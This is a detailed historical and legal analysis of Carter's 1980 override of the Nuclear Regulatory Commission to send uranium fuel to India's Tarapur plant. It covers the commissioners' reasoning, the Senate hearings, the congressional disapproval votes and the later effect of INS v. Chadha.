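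The Senate committee's explanation also supports the Commission's position more than Michel allowed. The committee said the extra six months were for exports "where the actual shipping process is a lengthy one", which sounds like an allowance for transport, not for indefinite delay in Washington. And if the deadline produced a harsh result, Congress had already provided a remedy in the presidential waiver.

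The Commission's reading therefore seems better, but not by as much as Bickwit claimed when he called State's position "not defensible". Two months earlier, another of the Commission's legal offices had called the same issue "an extremely close question" when considering a shipment to Spain. It advised that there was probably a deadline, but that the Commission could lawfully decide either way.

The dispute mattered even though Michel thought Section 128 did not bind Carter. Shipments within the grace period would be among the last of their kind, while allowing them outside it would be an exception that other countries could cite. Carter adopted State's reading in his message and said his order set no precedent. Michel counted only three other countries with pending fuel applications that could raise the same issue: South Africa, Argentina and Spain. When Senator Charles Percy suggested that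 India was a special case because it had filed on time, Ahearne replied that South Africa could say the same and had been waiting longer.

### India's promises and Ahearne's change of mind

The order covered the separate failure under Section 127 in only a short paragraph and referred readers to the Commission's earlier opinions. The commissioners' separate opinions and testimony show that they reached this conclusion for different reasons.

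Gilinsky and Bradford had held this view since 1978. The cut-off they had predicted had now arrived, and India had repeated that it would meet its obligations as long as the United States met its own.

Hendrie thought the problem followed from Section 128. He had been willing to accept India's promises during the grace period, but once the law required the supply to stop, he doubted that promises tied to that supply would hold.

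Ahearne applied his reasoning from 1979 to new facts. Desai was out of office, and Gandhi had returned to power in January 1980. Negotiations on full-scope safeguards had made no progress. In March Gandhi had told the Indian parliament that India would do whatever its development required, even if that meant "explosions or implosions". On 7 May the State Department told the Commission that she had not ruled out further "peaceful nuclear experiments". The signs of progress that had persuaded Ahearne to approve the last shipment had disappeared, and he concluded that he could no longer find that the Section 127 criteria were met.

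Ahearne was consistent, but his two votes suggest that the legal criteria are hard to separate from foreign policy. He told the Senate that making foreign policy was an inappropriate role for the Commission. Yet he changed his finding largely because India's government had changed, although the terms of the 1963 agreement were the same in both years.

The doubts about India's promises also blocked the replacement parts. Bickwit thought the full-scope condition did not apply directly to them. They came under Section 109, which sets similar conditions for reactor components. The commissioners could not find those conditions met either, so even a small order of pump parts had to go to the President.

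The Senate hearings left some doubt about whether the Commission would have refused the export on Section 127 alone. John Glenn asked what would have happened if Carter had waived full-scope safeguards before the Commission ruled. Gilinsky answered that the fuel would still have failed Section 127. Hendrie disagreed and thought a majority might well have approved it. Ahearne said that a waiver would have put the Commission roughly where it had been a year earlier, and that new information might have led him to the same result. His vote, with Hendrie's and Kennedy's, could have been enough for a licence. An early waiver was thus a more realistic alternative to an override than it appears from the order alone.

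### What the commissioners thought Carter should do

Some press coverage left out the Commission's statement that its refusal was not a recommendation for or against the exports. On 19 June the *New York Times* reported that the commissioners had found the shipments would violate the 1978 Act, and Senator Frank Church put this to Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher at a hearing the same morning. Christopher replied that the Commission had made no recommendation. Carter quoted the disclaimer in his message.

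The disclaimer reflected a real disagreement among the commissioners about whether India should get the fuel. Kennedy wrote that the law gave him no choice but to refuse the exports, and that he would support an override. He worried that other governments would not know whom to believe when an independent agency publicly rejected the State Department's advice and the President then reversed the agency's decision. Hendrie told the Senate that he would probably have voted for the exports if the law had let him weigh American foreign policy as a whole.

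Gilinsky wanted to withhold the fuel. He wrote that other countries would quickly seek similar exemptions if India received one. He told the senators that the United States should "stick with the act", and Bradford asked Gilinsky to convey his agreement. Ahearne declined to give an opinion, saying that "foreign policy is not the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's bag."

| Commissioner | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 | Own view in 1980 on sending the fuel |
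|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilinsky | Could not make the findings | Could not make the findings | Could not make the findings | Against |
| Bradford | Could not make the findings | Could not make the findings | Could not make the findings | Against |
| Hendrie | For a licence | For a licence | Could not make the findings | For |
| Kennedy | For a licence | For a licence | Could not make the findings (absent from the vote) | For |
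| Ahearne | Not yet a member | For a licence | Could not make the findings | Declined to say |

The four commissioners who had tied in 1978 were still evenly divided in 1980 on whether to send the fuel. They voted together because they agreed on what the law required once the grace period had ended. Carter could fairly say that he was not rejecting the Commission's advice on policy. But the finding was still substantive, because Congress had written the criteria to address the risks of uninspected plants and conditional promises.

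### An override announced in advance

Before the Commission ruled, State said what Carter would do. According to the *New York Times*, the administration made the announcement on 7 May, the day State sent its final views and nine days before the order. State confirmed it in a press statement two days later.

Gilinsky argued in his separate opinion that Carter should have either waived full-scope safeguards at the start and asked the Commission to consider only the other criteria, or waited for the views of both State and the Commission before deciding. He also believed that State had assured Carter that Section 128 did not apply, and that Carter had relied on this assurance when he allowed the announcement.

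In State's defence, Carter did not need the Commission's ruling to act on the first application. State pointed out in its letter of 7 May that the Commission's time to consider it had expired. Carter had the power to do everything threatened in the announcement, which also gave India an early answer after a long delay.

But the announcement may have made it harder for Carter to change his mind. When the *New York Times* reported his decision in June, it cited officials who said that Secretary of State Edmund Muskie and other aides had advised him to sign the order. Their main reason was that the United States had already told India the fuel would be sent.

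## Carter's case for sending the fuel, and how it held up

In his message to Congress, Carter argued that withholding the fuel would damage both non-proliferation and American security in Asia. He did not give the reason that those officials gave the newspaper, and he did not mention State's early announcement.

Carter's case had been much narrower when he signed Executive Order 12055 in April 1978, and it rested on non-proliferation alone. The White House told Congress that denying the fuel would seriously undermine efforts to persuade India to accept full-scope safeguards. It argued that because the United States had contracted years earlier to supply the fuel and India needed it for electricity, the two governments should use the grace period to look for terms both could accept.

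By 1980 the grace period had run out and India had not moved. Senator Abraham Ribicoff, who chaired one of the two committees holding the June hearings, counted two earlier American concessions: the failure to protest at India's use of American heavy water in the 1974 explosion, and the fuel shipment of March 1979. Neither had produced any progress, he said. Carter therefore needed a broader case for Executive Order 12218, which he signed on 19 June 1980. It authorised 39,718 kilograms of uranium and replacement parts for the reactors. In his message that day, Carter made five main claims:

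1. If the United States withheld the fuel, India could claim that Washington had broken the 1963 agreement and that India was now free to reprocess the spent fuel.
2. Supplying it would keep safeguards and other American controls on the fuel already in India.
3. It would also keep alive the talks on full-scope safeguards and on further nuclear explosions.
4. After the crisis in Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States needed closer ties with India, which could help to check Soviet expansion.
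5. Both applications fell within the grace period, so the order set no precedent for exempting anyone from full-scope safeguards.

The claim about precedent gave no reason to send the fuel. It was meant to limit the damage of doing so.

### The threat over the spent fuel

Deputy Secretary of State Christopher defended the order before the Senate committees on the day Carter signed it. India tied its obligations to the fuel supply, so he thought it would very likely consider itself free of them if the United States refused to send the fuel. His main example was that India might reprocess the spent fuel and burn the plutonium in the Tarapur reactors, and other countries might then see plutonium as a practical way to avoid depending on foreign uranium. The State Department added in a fact sheet that the United States could lose its vetoes over explosive use and transfers to other countries,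 as well as its right to buy surplus plutonium.

Henry Rowen, the Stanford professor, agreed that India was making this threat but drew the opposite conclusion. He called the plutonium in the spent fuel "a kind of hostage" and India's position blackmail. He argued that sending the fuel would only postpone the problem, because India expected to be free of all restrictions in 1993 anyway. By then it would have about two tons of plutonium instead of one.

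Gilinsky argued that the same reasoning would justify every later shipment. The plutonium stockpile would keep growing, so the United States would have more to lose each time it considered refusing. If officials were worried about a hundred bombs' worth of plutonium now, he told the senators, they would be twice as worried about two hundred. He doubted that the United States would cut off the fuel even after a second Indian explosion, because officials would then be even more afraid of losing control over the stockpile.

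This is a strong objection to supplying the fuel indefinitely, but a weaker one to a single shipment that allows time to work out something better. Christopher defended the order on those grounds, saying it would preserve India's obligations for another year or two and give the administration time for talks. Hendrie also rejected the idea that one approval would commit the United States to the rest, since any later application would have to be judged on its merits at the time. But nobody from the administration explained what, other than a larger stockpile, would be different in two years.

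The witnesses also disagreed about how likely India was to carry out the threat. Rowen thought it would probably hold back, because seizing the plutonium would seriously damage its relations with the United States. Hendrie expected a refusal to increase the pressure on India to reprocess, but he thought India would use the plutonium as reactor fuel rather than in explosives. Gilinsky pointed out that India had always planned its nuclear programme around plutonium, so the United States would hardly be driving it to reprocess.

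Rowen proposed sending the new fuel only if India returned the spent fuel. India had repaid just $11 million of a $72 million American loan for Tarapur, which ran for forty years at 0.75% interest, and he suggested writing off part of the debt in exchange for the plutonium. Gerard Smith, Carter's ambassador for non-proliferation, answered that bringing the spent fuel back would cost an estimated $50 million to $100 million and that no American state was keen to store it. He added that India did not want to discuss the idea until it knew whether Washington would honour the contract.

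Smith's objections were serious but mostly practical. Of the ideas raised at the hearings, only this one would have removed the threat altogether, and the cost Smith cited was not obviously too high for more than a ton of plutonium. India might not have agreed, though, and Rowen himself expected it to ask a high price.

### How much fuel India had

India would have a weaker claim that a refusal broke the agreement if it did not yet need the fuel. The 1963 agreement limited the enriched uranium India could hold to a full load for the reactors, plus whatever both parties thought necessary for the station's "efficient and continuous operation". Glenn argued that, because of this limit, the United States would not break its promise by withholding uranium that Tarapur did not need. He even suggested that the second shipment might violate the agreement by giving India too much.

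The Commission's staff had studied the question twice. In June 1979 they calculated that India already had enough fuel to run one reactor until December 1982 and the other until May 1983. The first disputed shipment would add more than a year to each. Smith gave a much shorter estimate at the hearings.

| Estimate by | With no new fuel | With the first shipment | With both shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
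| Commission staff, June 1979 | December 1982 and May 1983 | March and August 1984 | – |
| Gilinsky, May 1980 | Start of 1983 | – | About 1985 |
| Smith, June 1980 | – | – | About 1983 |

Much of the uncertainty came from not knowing how fast the reactors would use fuel. India replaced part of each reactor's fuel about once a year. The staff assumed that it would load 60 new assemblies (bundles of fuel rods) each time, because it had recently averaged 56, although the optimum was 85. The State Department told the Commission that loading only 60 to 65 had cut the reactors' power to about 70% of the design level, and that India was loading so few largely because it could not count on American deliveries.

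With the first disputed shipment, India would have had about 488 assemblies, enough for eight refuellings at the staff's rate but fewer than six at the optimum. The claim that India had fuel until 1983 was therefore reasonable only if the reactors kept running below capacity, partly because of the American delays. The staff noted that a shortage of storage space for spent fuel, which State had left out, was another possible cause.

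India's orders also seemed poorly matched to what the reactors used. Each assembly contained uranium at three levels of enrichment, and India was consistently short of the highest. After the first disputed shipment, it would have had enough of the highest grade for 402 new assemblies and enough of the lowest for 575. The staff calculated that an order with a different mix could use up the surplus and provide three more refuellings, but neither pending application corrected the mix.

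According to a second staff study, in January 1980, India appeared to have timed the orders to keep its fuel-fabrication plant at Hyderabad working normally, not to meet the reactors' needs. The plant needed new uranium delivered by air in August 1980, but the first shipment could wait until February 1982 if only the reactors' needs were considered.

The remaining dispute was over whether the United States owed India enough uranium to keep the plant running. Joseph Nye had told Glenn in a 1978 letter that it did, because the State Department based the required amount on the plant's normal operation. The agreement refers only to the power station, which favours Glenn's reading. But it also leaves the additional quantity to the opinion of both parties, and India could have quoted Nye's letter to show that American officials had shared its view. Smith warned that without new uranium the plant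 would have to shut within a couple of months, at considerable cost to India.

These figures supported separating the two shipments more than refusing both. The staff estimated that even the Hyderabad plant would not need the second shipment until September 1981. Ahearne agreed that it did not seem necessary yet. Hendrie thought that if the first shipment arrived and the plant kept working, India could hardly say that the United States was failing to supply it.

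Glenn wanted to delay the decision. The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would meet in August to review it, and GAO was due to report on the 1978 Act the following March. Rowen, Gilinsky and Senator Alan Cranston, who opposed the export, supported a delay. Christopher did not think waiting a year was realistic. He said India would make other arrangements if the United States did not decide during the current Congress.

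### Safeguards and further talks

State also feared the effect on the IAEA. If India expelled the inspectors from Tarapur, it would be the first country to withdraw a plant from safeguards. Smith said the agency's best authority had told the administration that this would be a severe blow to the whole system.

The safeguards at Tarapur did much less to limit India's own ability to make weapons. In a February 1981 letter to President Reagan, reprinted in the Congressional Record (1983), Glenn wrote that India's uninspected plants would eventually produce far more weapons-usable material than Tarapur. India had already made one explosive without Tarapur's fuel. The inspections were still worth keeping because they covered more than a ton of plutonium, but losing them would probably have mattered more as an example to other countries.

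Carter admitted that India's refusal to accept full-scope safeguards or rule out further explosions was a serious concern, and claimed only that the fuel would help the two governments narrow their differences. The State Department conceded in its fact sheet that continued talks might achieve nothing, but argued that ending them would guarantee failure.

Rowen answered that successive Indian governments had asserted their right to make nuclear explosives since the 1950s. American officials had often hoped that India would change its mind, but he thought they were fooling themselves and that the United States had little influence over India to lose.

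The opponents also argued that the United States had ways besides fuel to stay on good terms with India. Cranston noted that Carter had just proposed to sell India 3,700 anti-tank missiles. The United States had also given India more than $10 billion in development and food aid over three decades, including $388 million in development grants and loans since 1977. Glenn thought the United States could use such inducements in many ways to influence Indian nuclear policy without nuclear trade.

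The opponents had the better evidence on this point. Two years of supply and negotiation had produced no progress on safeguards, and the administration gave no sign that another year or two would produce any. But the approaching cut-off had not changed India's position either, so there was little reason to expect that an actual cut-off would.

### Afghanistan and the legal test

Christopher spent much of his testimony on the region. Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan in December 1979, and he said Indira Gandhi's government had since moved from an uncritical view of the invasion to calling for a prompt withdrawal. It had sent two senior envoys to Pakistan, and Gandhi had spoken out against critics of the failed American mission to rescue the hostages in Iran. He argued that refusing the fuel now would cast "a long shadow" over relations with India.

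He also worried about competition with Moscow. India had just agreed to buy $1.6 billion of Soviet weapons on generous terms. The two countries had been negotiating the deal for almost two years, so it was not simply a response to Afghanistan. Still, Christopher did not want the Soviet Union to become India's energy supplier as well. According to the State Department, Moscow had already offered to fuel Tarapur if the United States would not.

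Cranston doubted that a fuel contract would change India's view of the Soviet Union, because he expected that view to depend on much larger interests. Rowen thought Soviet supply might even be preferable, because Moscow generally required its customers to return their spent fuel. He also warned that nuclear support for India would look hostile to Pakistan, which the United States was trying to strengthen against the Soviet Union.

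Under questioning, however, Rowen conceded that this one decision would probably have little or no effect on Pakistan. Christopher expected Pakistan to be displeased but to continue its nuclear programme whatever Carter did. So the argument about Pakistan was weaker than some of the opponents' speeches suggested.

The Soviet Union may not have been the only alternative supplier. The historian Jayita Sarkar (2019), in *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”*, writes that Washington had identified France as a "non-US, non-Soviet option" by late 1979. Neither Carter's message nor Christopher's prepared statement mentioned this option. France was only a possibility then and did not take over until 1982, but if Sarkar's date is right, the administration was already considering it when it told Congress about the risk of Soviet supply.

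The need for Indian help against the Soviet Union was a reason separate from non-proliferation, and it would have been just as strong if Carter had been deciding on a non-nuclear export such as mining equipment. He more or less acknowledged this by writing that withholding the fuel would set back non-proliferation and could also jeopardise "other important U.S. interests".

Under Section 126, the defence and security ground was enough by itself to justify Carter's order. Carter therefore had a lawful basis for it even if he was wrong about the spent fuel, the safeguards and the talks, provided that better relations with India counted as a matter of defence and security. Few people in Washington would have disputed that in the months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

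Carter's strongest argument was that the United States needed India's help in Asia. The commissioners' findings did not bear on this argument, and no finding they could have made would have answered it.

Several senators apparently saw the decision as a choice between two goals. On 11 June Christopher and Smith briefed eight senators in private. Secretary of State Edmund Muskie reported in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter* (1980) that Glenn was "torn two ways" between regional politics and non-proliferation. Percy was ambivalent because he had helped write the 1978 Act, but he agreed that blocking the exports would be bad for the United States in South Asia. Jacob Javits advised Carter to argue that the exports were legally correct and good foreign policy.

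Carter went further than Javits had suggested by denying any conflict between non-proliferation and security in Asia. This made the order easier to reconcile with the 1978 Act, but it also made his case less believable. He would have met the legal test and described the choice more accurately if he had openly admitted that he was accepting some damage to non-proliferation for the sake of security in Asia.

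### Whether the order set a precedent

Frank Church, who chaired the second day of the hearings, pressed Christopher on how firm the limit was. Christopher had promised the administration would not treat applications filed after 10 September 1979 as falling within the grace period. But he had also said it was important not to rule out further supplies to India. Church observed that the administration could give the same reasons for another shipment the next year, or the year after that.

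Christopher replied that the two applications were unique because they fell within the grace period and came under a contract that India regarded as binding. Hendrie similarly said that India was the only country whose agreement tied its obligations to continued American fuel, so he did not think the decision would limit what the United States could do elsewhere.

Christopher then discussed the other countries that might ask for similar treatment. Brazil already had full-scope safeguards in practice, he said, and he was confident that Spain and Argentina were moving towards them. The United States had told South Africa that it would get no fuel without accepting the safeguards and committing to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. When Church asked whether the order would make these countries easier to persuade, Christopher admitted that it would not.

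The two sides gave opposite accounts of what American allies thought. Rowen said Europeans and Japanese he had spoken to took continued shipments to India as a sign that the United States was not serious about non-proliferation. Christopher said a refusal would make European governments more worried about American reliability. Both may have been right, since a government can want strict rules for India and dependable fuel for itself.

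Carter had a fair legal case for calling the order exceptional, because few other applications had met the filing deadline and none came under an agreement like India's. The political precedent was harder to limit. Carter had accepted help against the Soviet Union and a threat to end safeguards as reasons to override the Commission, and another country could offer the same help or make the same threat regardless of when it had filed.

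### Fuel, spare parts and spent fuel after 1980

After the Senate let the order stand, the administration sent only one of the two shipments and scheduled the second for later. This was close to the compromise the fuel figures had supported. The second shipment appears not to have gone out before France took over the supply in 1982.

India soon made the claims Carter had hoped to avoid. Glenn told the Senate in 1983 that, after the vote, Indian officials had begun saying publicly that they could reprocess the American fuel without permission and remove safeguards from Tarapur when the agreement expired. In February 1981 the *Washington Post* quoted V. N. Meckoni, who directed the Tarapur nuclear safety group, as saying there was "no question of permission" because the fuel belonged to India.

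The claim about safeguards after 1993 was not new. Carter had argued that the shipment would deprive India of a pretext for reprocessing, but an Indian official was now claiming the right to reprocess without any pretext. Glenn urged Reagan to withhold the second shipment until India gave assurances about the spent fuel and the safeguards. In April the State Department replied that it was reviewing the whole relationship.

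The argument over American deliveries ended when France agreed, with Washington's consent, to supply the fuel. India could keep Tarapur running, and the United States no longer had to choose between sending uranium and appearing to break its promise. Christopher had feared that the Soviet Union would take over as supplier, but it did not. India also did not have to accept full-scope safeguards.

Glenn complained that Washington had asked for too little in return. He said in the Congressional Record that the French agreement did not guarantee permanent safeguards on the new fuel or on material produced from it, and did not require a joint decision with the United States and France before India reprocessed the fuel. Glenn had led the opposition in 1980 and was still campaigning against nuclear trade with India, so he was not neutral. But the controls he listed were much the same as those Carter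 had given as reasons for sending American fuel.

By 1983 the two governments were arguing again, this time over spare parts. Failed fuel had contaminated the cooling water at Tarapur, and some workers were reportedly exposed to high levels of radiation. India urgently requested American parts. The Reagan administration promised to make sure India got them, either from the United States or from suppliers in Europe and Japan.

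Glenn and Senator Rudy Boschwitz proposed a resolution against supplying the parts unless India promised not to explode another nuclear device and accepted permanent safeguards on American-supplied plants. It would have expressed the Senate's opinion without binding Reagan. Glenn agreed that Tarapur was unsafe but doubted that the parts would solve the problem, because radioactive material had already settled in the pipes, pumps and valves. Much as in the 1980 argument over fuel, India needed something for Tarapur, and the senators wanted a concession before the United States helped provide it.

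The worst predictions about Tarapur itself did not come true. In 1983 the United States had still not agreed that safeguards could work at India's reprocessing plant, and the American spent fuel largely stayed in storage. When the 1963 agreement expired in 1993, India let the inspectors stay, although it had long claimed the right to expel them, and the following year it concluded a new safeguards agreement for the station with the IAEA. India had a practical reason to keep the inspectors because it still needed foreign fuel for Tarapur, some of which it later bought from China and Russia.

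Carter hoped India would accept full-scope safeguards, but it never did, and in May 1998 it tested five nuclear devices. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule requiring such safeguards, and Congress approved a new nuclear trade agreement with India. India put more of its civilian reactors under inspection but kept its weapons programme and several power reactors outside.

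Gilinsky warned in 1980 that the United States was probably considering a permanent exemption for India. India got one 28 years later, through new American legislation, after it had openly become a nuclear-armed state. That decision is hard to attribute to two shipments of reactor fuel.

His warning that many other countries would use the same gap as India held up less well. Spain joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1987 and South Africa in 1991, and Argentina and Brazil signed an agreement for full-scope safeguards, also in 1991. The senators had asked about these countries. This suggests that Carter's order did not do the lasting damage its opponents feared, though it does not prove the order was harmless, because domestic changes in government and security probably explain most of it.

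### What refusal would have changed

None of these events shows what India would have done if Carter had refused. The safeguards at Tarapur survived, as he had predicted they would if he sent the fuel. But they might also have survived a refusal. Rowen had predicted that India would not risk its relations with the United States by carrying out its threat.

The closest thing to a test came in 1993, when the agreement expired. India then believed it was free of its obligations, but it kept the safeguards. This counts somewhat in Rowen's favour, but the circumstances were very different. The agreement had run its full term, and India had received fuel for most of that time. A sudden American refusal in 1980 would have let Gandhi present the end of safeguards as a response to a broken promise.

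The 1998 tests are even harder to use as evidence for either side. They came eighteen years after the order, and India had other reactors that could supply plutonium outside safeguards. Supplying Tarapur did not prevent the tests, but there is no good reason to think that cutting off the fuel would have. The long gap between India's first explosion and the 1998 tests cannot be credited to Carter's order either.

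It is also unclear how much the shipment helped American relations with India. Gandhi's government already expected to receive the fuel when it began to criticise the Soviet invasion, before Carter signed the order. Only evidence from inside her government could show how much of that criticism was due to the expected fuel and how much to India's own interest in a Soviet withdrawal, and the administration did not offer Congress any.

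Glenn's proposed delay might have revealed more about India's intentions without doing much harm. By the Commission staff's figures, the reactors could have kept running at their reduced power into late 1982, although the Hyderabad plant would have had to slow down or stop. Washington could have used those months to find out whether India would really expel the inspectors and whether France was ready to supply the fuel.

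## The votes in Congress and the power to disapprove

Glenn did not get the delay he wanted, but opponents could still stop the fuel if both houses of Congress voted against Carter's order. In September 1980 the House voted three to one to disapprove it, but the Senate narrowly voted not to. Three years later the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions by this kind of vote. Section 126 still provides for such a vote, but it would almost certainly have no legal force today.

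### Sixty days to object

An override goes first to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Under the U.S. Code, the export cannot take place if both houses pass a concurrent resolution against it within sixty days of continuous session.

Such a resolution needs only a simple majority in each house, and the President cannot veto it. But because both houses must pass it, the President needs the support of only one. If either house rejects the resolution or never votes on it, the export can go ahead once the sixty days are over.

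Carter had that support in 1978. Richard Ottinger, a New York Democrat, sponsored a resolution against the first override, and the House rejected it on 12 July by 227 votes to 181, according to the congressional vote database Voteview (*95th Congress > House > Vote 1172*, 1978). The House vote was enough to let the order stand, regardless of the Senate's view. Environmentalists had argued that the fuel would encourage India's nuclear activities and damage American credibility.

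That summary comes from the League of Conservation Voters' *Uranium Export to India* (1978), part of a scorecard that rates members of Congress on environmental votes. The League also wrote that India would not let other nations inspect the Tarapur reactor, but did not mention that IAEA inspectors had been checking the station since 1971. It repeated the statement in *Nuclear Proliferation* (1980), when describing the 1980 vote.

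The 1978 vote seems to have made little lasting impression. A May 1980 statement in the Congressional Record (1980) called the new case the first major export dispute under the 1978 Act.

### Why the House turned against Carter

Carter knew before he signed the second order that he might lose the vote in the House. In April 1980 his advisers had asked him to choose between approving both pending fuel licences and approving only one for the time being. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the Department of Energy preferred approving only one. Energy thought Congress would be easier to persuade if the administration seemed to be keeping India "on a short leash".

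The other agencies wanted to approve both fuel shipments to India. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*, Brzezinski (1980) reported their view that a gesture to India should be gracious and that granting only one licence would spoil the effect. They added that the United States could stop either shipment if it found that India was planning another explosion. Carter chose to approve both shipments.

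The Commission's unanimous refusal in May made this choice look riskier. Brzezinski told Carter that it would "almost certainly" reduce the chances of getting the exports through Congress and that doing so would take more political effort. Jonathan Bingham, a House Democrat from New York, had sent word that he would introduce a resolution of disapproval if Carter overrode the Commission. Bingham suggested acting only on the earlier application, or at least submitting the two separately, because he expected the House to reject them if Carter sent them together. Carter wrote in the margin that he too was worried about "the wisdom of the earlier decision", presumably the one he had made in April.

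Carter nevertheless put both shipments into one order in June. By then the administration was fairly optimistic about the Senate. After Christopher briefed eight senators on 11 June, Muskie told Carter that a resolution would probably fail there even if it passed the House, provided further talks with senators went as well. Henry Jackson, a Washington Democrat, had spoken strongly for the exports, and two other Democrats, Paul Tsongas and Paul Sarbanes, seemed open to persuasion.

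Both committees voted against exporting the fuel on 10 September, the Senate committee by 8 to 7. The full House did the same on 18 September, by 298 to 98. The League of Conservation Voters' *Sale of Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980) gives the House vote as 298–97 in its text and 299–98 in its table, but newspapers and senators at the time gave it as 298–98.

The share of voting members who opposed Carter rose from 44% in 1978 to 75% in 1980. By then the grace period was over, India still refused full-scope safeguards, and Carter was overriding five commissioners instead of breaking a tie. Bingham argued that Congress should not let the President violate the clear intent of the 1978 Act, and the Commission's finding made that argument much easier to defend. Carter's supporters in the House contended that India was really being punished for its closeness to the Soviet Union, according to a *New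 York Times* report quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

It is not entirely clear which resolution the House passed. The League names Bingham's Resolution 367, which Voteview describes as covering only the later of the two shipments. The Senate voted on another House measure, Resolution 432, which opposed uranium exports to India more generally. The State Department told its embassy that the House vote had made the two chambers' resolutions consistent, so a Senate vote for disapproval would complete Congress's disapproval.

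### The letters between Church and Muskie

Frank Church, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had questioned the administration sharply in June about whether the order would set a precedent. On 9 September, the day before his committee voted, he wrote to Muskie asking for written assurances that the administration would not authorise the second shipment until Tarapur needed the fuel, would consult Congress before authorising it, and would not let it go if India exploded another nuclear device.

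Muskie agreed the next day, and Church read the letters into the record at the committee's meeting. A summary appears in the notes to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in India* (1980). In the telegram, Muskie said the department was "disappointed but not discouraged" by the committee's vote and would base its campaign in the full Senate on his letter. He hoped India would meanwhile show patience and restraint.

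### The Senate vote of 24 September

The Senate debated the resolution for more than seven hours. Church, now leading the administration's side, argued that disapproval would weaken Carter's position throughout southwest Asia. Others cited India's recent arms deal with Moscow and its recognition of the Vietnamese-backed government in Cambodia as reasons to strengthen American influence in New Delhi.

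The opponents drew the opposite lesson from the same events. Senator Bob Dole (1980), in *Sale of Nuclear Fuel to India Would Undercut Our Nonproliferation Commitment*, said India based its security decisions on much larger concerns than a fuel shipment. He thought India's doubtful friendship was not worth sacrificing the 1978 Act. He also considered India's use of American heavy water in 1974 a direct breach of its promises.

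Dole had a good point about how little influence the fuel would bring, but he misdescribed the Commission's ruling. He said the commissioners had unanimously decided that the shipment "would violate U.S. interests", when they had ruled only on the legal criteria. The mistake helped his case by making Carter appear to reject the Commission's advice on what was good for the country.

Glenn warned that the export would deal "a grievous blow" to American efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons. After the vote he said it would be practically impossible to persuade other countries to accept safeguards, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uranium sale refuels nuclear debate*. Spain, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil later accepted safeguards, which suggests that he was too pessimistic.

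More than twenty senators had been wavering, and Carter, who was campaigning for re-election, telephoned several senators from Air Force One. The resolution to block the fuel failed by 48 votes to 46, with six senators not voting. Democrats opposed it by 31 to 24, while Republicans supported it by 22 to 17, so Carter needed Republican votes to win. Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat who had just challenged Carter for the nomination, and Jesse Helms, a conservative Republican, both voted for the resolution.

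Carter's margin was slightly safer than it looks, because his opponents needed two of the 48 to change sides. One switch would have tied the vote at 47, and a tied resolution fails.

The White House welcomed the result as bipartisan and said it would support U.S. talks with India about full-scope safeguards (Carter's *Shipment of Nuclear Fuel to India*, 1980). The Indian government was grateful for the fuel, but said on 25 September that its safeguards policy had not changed. It also announced that it had applied that month for another 19.8 tons of uranium.

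### What the concession was worth

Muskie had formally conceded little. The 1978 Act already required the United States to stop nuclear exports after another Indian explosion unless the President decided otherwise, so for the second shipment Muskie had given up only that exception. He had agreed to consult Congress, but the administration would still make the decision. The Commission staff estimated that India would not need the second shipment until September 1981, so waiting would do little harm for a year. The letters were only a political promise from an administration that faced an election in November.

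Still, the arrangement was close to the one Carter had turned down in April. He had authorised both shipments but would send only one at first. When Muskie explained this to the Indian foreign minister, Narasimha Rao, on 2 October, Rao replied that Tarapur needed the second shipment immediately because past delays had kept the plant running below capacity. Muskie asked his officials to find out when India would really need the second shipment.

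The first shipment arrived within months, but the second never did. In April 1981 Rao told the Lok Sabha that India was still waiting for it. By then American officials had said their laws left no hope of continued supplies and had suggested ending the 1963 agreement amicably. In October 1982 Rao told the upper house that only one of the two shipments had come, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Oral Answers to Questions* (1982).

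The concession therefore helped keep almost 20 tonnes of uranium out of India, half of what Carter had authorised. The letters were only part of the reason, since they did not legally bind Ronald Reagan, who became President in January 1981. But if Carter had sent both shipments in the autumn of 1980, Reagan could not have withheld the second.

The letters probably also helped Carter win the Senate vote. They did not persuade a majority of the committee, but they gave undecided senators a way to support him without agreeing to send all the fuel at once. They may also have kept the Senate from rejecting the second shipment separately. Bingham had suggested that Congress might treat the two applications differently, and the case for sending the second shipment immediately was weak. If the Senate had voted on it alone, without Muskie's promises, the opponents might well have found two more votes.

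### How *INS v. Chadha* changed the check

The Senate vote was one of the last times Congress could use this power and be confident that it was valid. Jagdish Rai Chadha had come to the United States on a student visa in 1966 and stayed after it expired. An immigration judge suspended his deportation, partly because it would cause him extreme hardship. The law let either house of Congress cancel such a suspension, and the House did so for Chadha and five other people.

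In *INS v. Chadha*, decided on 23 June 1983, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the legislative veto was unconstitutional. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for six of the nine justices that Congress is legislating when it changes the legal rights or duties of people outside the legislative branch. Both houses must therefore pass the measure and send it to the President to sign or veto.

The vote against Chadha met neither requirement. A concurrent resolution under Section 126 meets the first, because both houses have to pass it, but not the second, because it never goes to the President. In an article of 22 July 1983, which he had reprinted in the Congressional Record (1983), Senator Rudy Boschwitz wrote that the extent of the ruling was uncertain because *Chadha* concerned a one-house veto while the 1978 Act required both houses.

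The Court had already dealt with the distinction. Two weeks after *Chadha*, it affirmed a decision striking down a two-house veto over Federal Trade Commission rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026). The Court gave no opinion, but Justice Byron White, who dissented in both cases, called the result "hardly surprising" after *Chadha*. It is therefore very hard to argue that the veto in Section 126 is valid.

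Presidents had doubted such provisions for decades. In 1932 Herbert Hoover offered Congress what scholars usually consider the first legislative veto, in return for power to reorganise the government, and within a year he questioned its constitutionality. When Carter signed the 1978 Act, he stated similar reservations about its many concurrent-resolution clauses. In June 1978, three weeks before the House voted on his first override, he told Congress that his administration would consider such resolutions seriously but not regard them as legally binding.

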